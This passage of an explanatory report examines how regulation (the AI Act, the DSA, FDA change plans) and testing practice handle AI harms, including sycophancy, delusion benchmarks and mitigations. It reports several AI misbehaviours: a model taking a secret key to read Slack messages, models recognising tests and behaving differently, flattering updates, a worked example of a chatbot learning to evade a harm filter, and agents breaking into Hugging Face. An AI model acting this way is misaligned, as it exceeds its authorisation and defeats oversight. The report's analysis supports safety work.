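The European Union's AI Act applies some of the same ideas to other products and makes them compulsory. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertisements, sales statements and technical documents all count as evidence of that purpose. A company that advertises a chatbot as a companion would therefore struggle to claim that it sells an office tool. Article 3(13) gives the familiar definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds that the other systems with which an AI system interacts may also be AI systems.

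Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks of intended use and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must repeat this throughout the system's life, using what it learns after release. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain. It must also give deployers the information they need, but a warning can't replace a feasible redesign. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it does not make providers responsible for everything users do.

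Article 15(4), as published in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loop with suitable measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a system receives differ from the data it learned from. Another cause is a change of equipment, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine.

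This duty addresses the kind of feedback loop that the patrol software in the urn model creates, and the discount that Ensign and colleagues tested would be an obvious way to meet it. But the duty might not apply to that software. The high-risk list mostly covers police systems that assess individual people, so software that only forecasts places may fall outside it. It is also unclear whether the wording covers software that a vendor retrains and reissues every month, because strictly speaking no copy learns in use, even though the feedback loop is the same.

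The list includes systems meant for placing targeted job advertisements, but a platform could argue that its delivery system is meant for advertisements of every kind. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk. Since February 2025, though, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation, where this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's "objective" or only its "effect", so a company couldn't escape it merely because nobody had intended its chatbot to single out vulnerable users. It would be harder to prove that a chatbot had distorted a man's behaviour, in the required sense, by agreeing with him about street lights.

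Articles 9 and 15 don't bind anybody yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Systems for listed uses such as employment, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, as National Law Review explains. Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

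The Omnibus also added a rule that ties design to misuse unusually closely. From 2 December 2026, it bans certain AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such images, or if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, which the preamble says includes foreseeable attempts to get around them without significant technical modification. The ban therefore covers the equivalent of the fake hand, which the car standard leaves out. The suggested safeguards range from cleaning the training data to detecting abusive users, so a provider may need both design changes and use controls.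 A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

The closest general American equivalent is the voluntary risk management framework for AI published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Barrett and colleagues wanted to extend it to unintended uses and misuses. They point out that insurers and courts may come to expect developers to follow such guidance as part of taking due care, so it could matter even if no statute requires it.

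### Feeds that keep people watching

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a broader approach. Article 34 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of their services, including algorithmic systems, or from how people use them. These risks include harm to children and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. A platform can't leave out a risk by classifying it as misuse, and Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing its recommendation system or terms of use.

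The European Commission has applied this to TikTok, whose feed learns what keeps people watching. About 170 million people in the EU use TikTok, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommendation system. The Commission says TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm its users, including minors and vulnerable adults.

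The Commission also suggested that TikTok should redesign these core features rather than rely on optional user controls, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. This is close to the order of remedies in Article 9 of the AI Act. Redesign makes particular sense for a feature that weakens self-control, because a time limit that users can switch off depends on the self-control that the feature weakens.

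TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026). They are preliminary, so TikTok can still respond and no breach has been established. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to IT-Online. The findings group fixed features, such as the endless feed, with a learned one, the recommendation system. The feed would be endless even if a person chose the videos, so the case could succeed without establishing how much of the harm comes from learning. Slaughter and May ask how platforms can comply and still pursue their commercial aim of attracting and engaging users. This is hard for a company whose recommendation system learns from engagement, because a successful redesign would probably make the system score worse on its own objective.

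### Permission to keep learning

American makers of medical devices need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices that rarely change better than programs that improve with data. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without another submission.

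The FDA's guidance divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, which generally have to keep the device within its intended use. The maker also sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A maker could use the plan to retrain its software on images from more hospitals or make it work with another scanner, but not to turn a program that detects pneumonia into one that detects cancer.

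Suppose the pneumonia program finds 92% of cases. Its plan lets the maker retrain it every three months and requires a test on 5,000 images never used in training. The maker may release an update only if the program still finds at least 92% of cases overall and at least 88% in every age group. One update raises the overall figure to 94% but finds only 81% of cases in patients over 80. The maker has to keep the old version because the plan set a minimum for each age group in advance.

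An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It uses AI to guide medical staff without specialist training as they take ultrasound images of the heart. The authorisation included a plan for future modifications, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law.

The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, but a plan works best when the maker retrains in batches and tests each new version, because a device that changed after every patient would leave little time for testing. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI. Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

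### Rules for learning and rules for outputs

| Rule | What it covers about learning | What it covers about outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Little; learned software is one possible source of insufficiency | How the car behaves, including with an inattentive driver |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data sets, training and retraining | Unsafe outputs of learned components |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Training data and feedback loops | Accuracy, robustness, and risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse |
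| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Recommendation systems as a source of risk | Effects on users and society |
| FDA change plan | The data, method and limits for each planned change | The performance each update must reach |

Rules about outputs are easier to write and leave engineers free to choose a method. They work well if the outputs don't change after testing. A change plan is better for a system that keeps learning, because the regulator approves the procedure that produces later versions. Under such a plan, the chatbot's maker would have to state in advance that it will tune on users' ratings every month, test each version on long conversations with simulated users who hold false beliefs, and withhold any version that agrees with them too often.

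Such a plan depends on a narrow purpose and a measurable result. A pneumonia program has both, because doctors can eventually establish who had pneumonia. The maker of a general assistant, which has neither, would have to choose which of its many uses to test.

None of these rules prescribes a system's objective. Data requirements and feedback-loop duties would help with the patrol software, but would do much less about a chatbot whose ratings accurately show that users like flattery. The Commission's case against TikTok comes closest to challenging an objective, but the company would still decide what its feed learns to maximise instead.

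## How does the framing change what is tested?

Before a company releases a new version of its chatbot, its testers must decide what kind of user to imagine. Under the misuse framing, they imagine someone who wants something dangerous from the chatbot and keeps trying after it refuses. Under the design framing, they imagine the man with the street lights, or a student with an essay, and watch what the chatbot tends to do. A model can pass one set of tests and fail the other.

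### Two test programmes for one system

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the safety tests of the company's flagship model, contains both programmes. For the first, OpenAI used red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. It tested Astra with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse, and counted how often Astra refused. In a harder version, the attacking program read each answer and changed its approach, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

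That standard is strict because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers also measure what a model would add to an attacker's abilities. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

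For the second programme, OpenAI ran long conversations between Astra and simulated users who were unwell, were thinking of harming themselves or had grown emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Each conversation developed in response to what Astra wrote, and OpenAI measured the share of Astra's messages that complied with its policies. It also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each, and had Astra and its predecessor each write a new one. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour and 73 of the predecessor's. In one case, a user asked about duplicate notifications, without requesting anything improper, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

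| | Tests for misuse | Tests for design |
|---|---|---|
| The imagined user | Wants a harmful result and keeps trying | Uses the system as people usually do |
| What counts as failure | One unsafe answer in many attempts | A harmful tendency across many conversations |
| What testers measure | Refusals, successful attacks, added capability | Agreement with false beliefs, behaviour late in long conversations, what the reward model prefers, problems after release |
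| What they miss | Harm that nobody asked for | Attacks that ordinary users don't try |

A chatbot that refused every attacker and flattered everyone else would get a perfect score in the first column. The man with the street lights asks for nothing forbidden, so the chatbot has nothing to refuse. The second column can miss attacks. A trick that one user in ten million knows will probably not appear in 54,218 ordinary tasks, but anyone can use it once someone posts it online.

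### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it found out what its tests had missed. It published two accounts within about a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives much more detail about the training and tests.

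OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

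This can happen without anyone changing the main signal itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering reply 1 point above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores 0.12 points higher overall. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.16 points higher.

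OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the new model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But A/B tests judge a model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. A test that measures success by the training objective is unlikely to reveal a fault in that objective.

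Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before launch. The safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI therefore had a working programme to test for misuse but only informal checks for this kind of design failure.

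OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release caught the problem quickly, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many may have been exposed to the flaw before OpenAI corrected it.

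OpenAI afterwards decided that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, should be enough to block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or the testers' judgement. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides when a tester's unease is serious enough to stop a launch, and in April it overruled that kind of warning. Its explanation of the cause is also tentative, and outsiders can't check it without the reward weights and test results.

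### Harm that a random sample misses

Most of the people in OpenAI's trial may have had good reason to like the update. An average is a poor guide to a harm that falls on few people. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, that 30% of their conversations go wrong, and that nobody else's do. If everyone uses the chatbot equally often, the overall failure rate is $0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.6\%$. The chance that a test of 300 random conversations finds no case at all is

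$$(1-0.006)^{300} \approx 0.16.$$

About one in six such tests would show no failures by the chatbot, and a typical test would show only about two, which a busy reviewer could dismiss as flukes.

If testers sample by group instead, they are more likely to find the problem with ten conversations with vulnerable users than with 300 random ones, because the chance of missing it is then only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. If they take 150 conversations from each group, they should find about 45 failures among the vulnerable users, and they can weight the two results by the groups' real sizes to recover the overall rate of 0.6%. But they now know less about everybody else. Even if all 150 of the other conversations go well, the true failure rate there could still be as high as 2%. Since that group includes almost all users, a 2% rate would mean more failures in total than the problem they found.

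Testers also have to find the vulnerable users. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 300 random messages would include none about 97% of the time. OpenAI compares the search to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It therefore also builds test sets from conversations especially likely to go wrong. Failure rates on these sets are much higher than in normal use, as OpenAI warns, so they can't be used to estimate how many people the chatbot harms.

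A larger sample doesn't help if the chatbot keeps learning after the test. Suppose testers correctly find that it endorses users' false beliefs 5% of the time. The company then tunes it on ratings every month, and the reward is half a point higher when it endorses a false belief than when it doesn't. By the tuning formula in the chatbot example, with $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. After six rounds, the odds are about 20 times as high, and the chatbot endorses false beliefs 51% of the time.

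Auditing the objective could give an earlier warning. Testers can write pairs of replies, one that agrees with a false belief and one that gently disagrees, and check which the reward model scores higher. If agreement scores half a point higher, they know before any user has had a bad conversation that tuning will push the chatbot toward agreement. They can't predict from this how the finished chatbot will behave with a particular person, so they still have to repeat the conversation tests on every new version.

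### What later tests have found

Companies now report much more about agreeableness and users in distress than before April 2025. OpenAI claimed significant progress in minimising sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 that August. In October it announced that it would routinely test future models for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an automatic grader judged that an updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5.

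Part of that difference may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. If testers collect cases in which existing models did badly, those models will look worse than they usually are, and almost any replacement will look better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The researchers took transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and selected stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. In the stretches they chose for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, 86.2% of the original replies showed it. GPT-4o had written most of the selected replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same messages, the figure was 50.3%.

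Some of the improvement since then is real. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, far below GPT-4o's second result. But progress was uneven. A version of Grok 4.20 reached about 70%. Among Anthropic's models, the larger Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal relationship with the user about twice as often as the small Haiku 4.5.

Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages. OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations the previous October. The two results concern different models and measure different things. OpenAI tested conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm, so a model could do well by refusing. Moore and colleagues checked whether the model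 tried to discourage the user, which it can fail to do even when it withholds instructions.

The choice of test user can matter more than the length of the conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same 30 people twice, once in distress and once in equal distress with a delusion. With the delusion, three small open models confirmed it at least partly in 53–61% of their replies and a larger one in 41%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%. Without the delusion, all six models stayed below 6%, so a tester who tried only the users without delusions would have found almost no difference between the models. Prompting the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce how often they confirmed delusions.

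A low rate of agreement isn't always good. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that many sycophancy tests penalise a model for just acknowledging a user's feelings, which could push developers towards cold and dismissive chatbots. They ran ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user adapted to the model's answers, and found that leading models either drifted into sycophancy or became robotically detached. *SPINE* (2026) grades how firmly a model holds its position at each turn of a conversation, for up to 25 turns, so it can detect partial concessions that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

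Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky requests about suicide and self-harm and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. In its June 2026 system card for two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed some regressions in how they responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with these issues by changing the system prompt of its own chat service. Other companies that build on the same models write their own prompts, so they may not get the correction. Outside researchers who test a model through the developer interface may also see different behavior from what the app's users see, which is why *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited chatbot interfaces separately.

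### What 1,331 incidents involving children suggest

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, approached the problem from the other end, starting with harm that people had already reported. They collected 1,331 incidents in which AI was involved and a child was harmed or plausibly at risk, most of them from the OECD's incident monitor. Two researchers coded each one for the kind of harm and for the failure most directly connected with it. The failures fell into four families:

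| Family of failures | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and context | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse and abuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| Behaviour of the model | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone, though necessary, cannot anticipate the AI harms to children that appear most often in public reports. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls who had never used it, so no control on the girls' use could have protected them. The boy in the Character AI lawsuit had spent months with the chatbot, and every reply could have passed a test that grades one reply at a time. Near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Any detector makes mistakes, but the school had no step for a person to check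 the alarm first.

These cases are a good reason to test the whole arrangement, including the people who act on the output. The totals are harder to interpret. The deployment family includes 146 incidents of overreliance or misleading humanlike design, even though a chatbot's maker designs its humanlike manner. It also includes Snap's decision to put a chatbot in an app with many young users, where the chatbot discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Snap could have changed the chatbot or kept children away from it, so the case fits either framing. The coders' agreement on failures (an alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) was also low enough that Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional. The coders disagreed most about boundaries such as that between improper and malicious use.

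The title also claims more than the study tested. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the systems involved had passed any benchmark, so their data can't show how often a system with good scores goes on to harm a child. Their incident count, like others, also tends to miss slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, which a long simulated conversation might detect.

### The case against broad tests of tendencies

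Tests of tendencies take a lot of computation, and it isn't obvious when to stop testing. A jailbreak test can work with one prompt and one reply, but a test of a tendency may need a long conversation. In a conversation of 20 messages, a model processes about 10 earlier messages before an average reply. If 350 messages come before that conversation, it processes about 36 times as many. Moore and colleagues kept most of their tests short partly because of this extra computation, and partly because nobody could reliably remove personal details from such long transcripts. Somebody also has to decide which tendencies to test. In April 2025, OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no launch test for it, and there may be other tendencies that nobody has named.

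Even when testers know what they are looking for, they may disagree about what counts as a good reply. The clinicians who assessed OpenAI's models agreed only 71–77% of the time. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge to save money, and Moore and colleagues' judge matched human labels 77.9% of the time. Such a judge can still compare two models over thousands of replies, but a difference of two or three points is a weak basis for blocking a launch.

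The users are often artificial as well. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built its simulated users from people's old Reddit posts because no real conversations were available. *SimAI* (2026) tested three leading models with 42 simulated vulnerable users and found failures like those experts had found by role-playing patients, but it leaves open whether the findings carry over to real conversations. Simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* become more distressed on a fixed schedule and reach thoughts of self-harm or violence in the last four of 16 turns, whereas a real person might end the conversation and call a relative.

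Moore and colleagues replayed real transcripts, which avoids inventing a user. But the next message in the transcript answers what the old chatbot wrote, so the researchers can't see whether a better reply would have changed the conversation. A company can come closest to ordinary use because it has the user traffic. OpenAI checked its simulated coding tasks by asking another model to pick the real version from each pair. The model picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

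The most worrying objection is that a capable model may behave better when it recognises a test. In those coding simulations, OpenAI found signs in 9.6% of Astra's written reasoning that the model suspected a test, up from 2.8% for its predecessor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41–51% of its own samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. When OpenAI repeated its comparison without the tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

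Models' ability to recognise tests also affects misuse testing, but less when testers only want to know what a model can be made to do. If an attacker gets dangerous instructions out of a model, they are dangerous whether or not the model knew it was being tested. But a gentle, sensible reply to a simulated man with a delusion is useful evidence only if a real man with that delusion would get the same reply. None of these studies measured how often models recognise simulated patients, though a patient who gets worse every four turns may be easy to spot.

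## What belongs in the specification, and what should be left to controls on use?

Suppose the chatbot company's testers now know roughly how often the chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs. The company can change what the chatbot learns to do, restrict what it learns from, block some of its replies, or restrict who uses it. Each measure works against only some harms and has drawbacks.

### Where a maker can intervene

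The most direct measure is to change the objective. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that identical traffic models suggest different routes depending on whether the software minimises travel time or fuel. A feed also has very different effects if it promotes posts likely to get long comments instead of likes. The chatbot company could ask users a month later whether the advice had helped, instead of collecting an immediate thumbs up. That would reduce the reward for flattery, but fewer people would answer, and the man with the street lights might still be grateful after a month. A new objective can also cause new problems. For example, a feed that favours long comments may promote quarrels, because quarrels produce them too.

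The maker can instead keep the objective and add constraints. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) gives the example of a planning program asked to catch as many fish as possible with little effort. The program proposes fishing with bombs, so its owner has to add a rule against that. Constraints suit harms that people can describe in advance. When Google used a learning system to cool its data centres, it checked the system's actions at two layers against safety limits set by human operators, according to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022). Such limits usually reduce performance somewhat, and they fail when nobody has thought of the right one. For example, if the owner forbids only bombs, the program may next propose poisoning the lake.

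A company can also limit the feedback a system learns from. Meta designed BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it released in 2022, to learn from helpful feedback but not from unhelpful or dangerous responses. Microsoft could have protected Tay similarly. The chatbot company could also ignore ratings from conversations about health or persecution, where a user's approval is a poor guide, but it would lose data on the subjects where the chatbot most needs to improve. Limiting feedback also can't remove a tendency to agree that the model had before anyone rated it, like the one Yao and colleagues found.

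Freezing the system at release keeps the tested version in use and prevents it from learning bad behavior from its users, but it also prevents useful learning. If Matthias's elevators had been frozen before the conference, they would never have learned to wait on floor 34. As a compromise, change plans like the FDA's allow updates that pass tests agreed in advance. A frozen system keeps every fault it had at release, and the people around it keep changing. Gilbert and colleagues note that a chatbot can be technically static and still affect how people search and write. The next version may then learn from what those people have written.

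Filters on outputs are quick to add and don't require retraining. They work best when a single output is recognisably harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, but they can't catch harm caused by a missing output, such as a job advertisement that a woman is never shown. Filters also stop some harmless outputs and take computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a related check that OpenAI runs on its most capable models when they use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to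 run the monitored models.

Controls on use are the best of these measures against people who want to do harm, because they don't depend on what the system has learned. They can also keep a system out of settings it can't handle, for instance by keeping children off a companion chatbot. But they reduce honest users' access or privacy, and determined users may get around them, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did when she returned with a second account. The controls also don't help the man with the street lights unless the company first finds him among its users.

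### Training against an imperfect filter

Companies can combine these measures, for example by using a filter to measure harm during training, but this can make the filter much less useful.

Let $V(b)$ be the value of a behaviour $b$ to users and $H(b)$ the harm it does. A maker who wants as much value as possible without exceeding a harm limit $h$ has to solve

$$\max_b\; E[V(b)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[H(b)] \le h.$$

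Engineers often replace the limit with a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of harm, and train the system to maximise $E[V(b)] - \lambda E[H(b)]$. A higher penalty corresponds to a stricter limit.

Now suppose the chatbot could respond to delusions in three ways. It could endorse them openly (P), endorse them in careful language that a filter rarely recognises (Q), or gently disagree (R). With invented numbers and a penalty of 3, the scores are:

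| Behaviour | Value | True harm | Share the filter catches | Score, penalty on caught harm | Score, penalty on true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: open endorsement | 100 | 10 | 90% | 73 | 70 |
| Q: careful endorsement | 105 | 10 | 20% | 99 | 75 |
| R: gentle disagreement | 92 | 1 | 90% | 89.3 | 89 |

If the penalty applies to true harm, R scores higher. If it applies only to the harm that the filter catches, Q scores higher, because only 2 of its 10 units of harm count against it. The chatbot can then learn to evade the filter without being taught to, because careful endorsement scores higher. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations before training, and their booking chatbot began talking users out of travelling.

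The same filter would have worked better if the company had kept it out of training. It blocks 9 units of harm and lets 1 through on a chatbot that already does P, but lets 8 through on one that has learned to do Q.

A hard limit has the same weakness as a penalty. If the company allows at most 2 units of caught harm, Q passes and has the highest value, whereas a limit of 2 units on true harm would leave only R. A larger penalty helps in this example, because R overtakes Q once the penalty on caught harm exceeds about 11.8. But if the filter caught only 5% of Q's harm, it would register 0.5 units for Q and 0.9 for R. A larger penalty would then lower the score of R, the safer behaviour, by more than Q's, so no penalty would be large enough to put R ahead.

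The maker should therefore penalise true harm where it can, and keep at least one good check out of training. OpenAI recommends something similar for its models' written reasoning, which it monitors for signs of misbehaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that score a model in training should not see its reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the monitor.

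But true harm is rarely measurable. If the company knew what share of the harm the filter caught, it could divide the caught harm by that share, much as the police in the urn example discount crimes in districts they visit often. Q's 2 units divided by 20% would give the correct 10. To learn that share, the company needs people to review a random sample of conversations without relying on the filter, and to repeat the review whenever training changes the chatbot's behaviour. Reviewers also miss harm that doesn't appear in the transcript, such as when a man stops taking his medication three weeks after a conversation that looked friendly.

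### Objectives that ignore influence on the user

Designers may not need to measure harm if they can remove the system's incentive to cause it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer first marks some part of the world as delicate, such as a reader's political opinions. The system then gets credit for how its actions affect its reward, except when they do so by changing the delicate part.

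Suppose a news feed can show a varied or narrow range of articles. For every 100 articles shown, the varied feed gets 30 clicks this month and 30 next month. The narrow feed gets 28 this month and, because it narrows readers' interests, 40 next month. Under the ordinary objective, the narrow feed scores higher, 68 to 60. Under the path-specific objective, the designer scores next month's articles against the interests readers would have had without the narrowing. The narrow feed is then credited with 28 clicks in each month, or 56 in total, so the varied feed scores higher.

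A penalty for changing people would give the feed an incentive to hold their interests fixed, one of the dangers Krueger and colleagues warned about. This objective avoids that too, but it doesn't stop the feed from changing people by accident. If the narrow feed got 32 clicks from readers whose interests hadn't changed, it would win with a score of 64, and readers' interests would still narrow.

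The designer also needs a good causal model, because the company can observe only the readers it has already influenced. And someone has to decide which influences are delicate. An app that teaches Spanish is meant to change what its users know, so an objective that excluded that change would not reward it for teaching.

The method also addresses only part of the problem with flattery. The man with the street lights gives a thumbs up because of what he already believes, so the chatbot can earn the rating without changing him. A path-specific objective could remove the incentive to make him more dependent for the sake of later ratings, but he would still get the flattering reply.

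### Writing down what a system optimises

Each of these measures depends on choices that the company's users never see and that its own staff may forget. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues want designers to record these choices in a Reward Report, which they update for as long as the system is in use. The report's six sections cover the system and who runs it, what the system optimises and why, the people and organisations it affects, its technical details, the results of evaluations, and a plan for maintenance.

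The section on what the system optimises separates performance metrics, which guide training or tuning, from oversight metrics, which the designers watch but leave out of the reward. It also lists known failures of similar systems. For the chatbot, the performance metric might be thumbs ratings, the oversight metric might be the share of replies that endorse a false belief, and the known failure might be flattery. The maintenance section might require a new review every three months, or sooner if more than 2% of replies endorse a false belief. A changelog records each update, the reason for it and what the company has learned since.

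The changelog matters because Gilbert and colleagues think it unrealistic to write every specification in advance. They want to remove the sharp division between specifying a system beforehand and evaluating it afterwards. A harm that first appears as an odd case in use can be added to the next version's requirements, with a record of who decided what. In their report on BlenderBot 3, which they wrote with help from the chatbot's designers, they ask, for example, which outputs would make Meta take it offline and who can veto its operation.

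A Reward Report could also help an injured person in court. To prove negligence, plaintiffs generally have to show that a careful company could have foreseen the harm, which is difficult when nobody can explain how the model reached its output. In their white paper, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues propose that designers record the alternatives they considered and the risks of each. If a company listed flattery as a known failure in its chatbot's report and still chose thumbs ratings, it could hardly argue that the flattery was unforeseeable.

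The same white paper illustrates how responsibility might be divided with the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that has learned to game the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood. If the designers failed to document the behaviour, they may be at fault. If they documented the risk and city planners approved the fleet anyway, the planners share the fault. If the fleet's managers hid the documents from everyone else, suspicion falls on the managers.

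Gilbert and colleagues also match three kinds of feedback to branches of law:

| Feedback | What it means for a chatbot | Risk | Branch of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | It chooses each word in light of the conversation so far | Its owner gains too much control over a whole field | Antitrust |
| Behavioural | Ratings change how later versions respond | The system earns rewards by unwanted means | Liability |
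| Exogenous | People change how they search, write or seek advice | The measure stops tracking what people care about | Administrative law |

Liability law is a natural match for a chatbot that learns to flatter. Administrative law is a looser match for a chatbot that changes how people write, because administrative law mainly governs public agencies, and a private chatbot can have this effect without taking over any task of the state.

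A more serious weakness is that companies may leave known failures out of a Reward Report, because plaintiffs could use it against them, as Bowen Wan's parents have used the Model Spec. Regulators could require particular entries, and Gilbert and colleagues hope that Reward Reports will eventually become part of official certification. Their papers illustrate Reward Reports with several systems but don't test whether the reports prevent harm.

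### A safety case before training continues

Some harms occur before a system has any users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing, so better terms of use could not have stopped them. Two months later, OpenAI proposed requirements for the training process itself.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI systems as well as deploying them.

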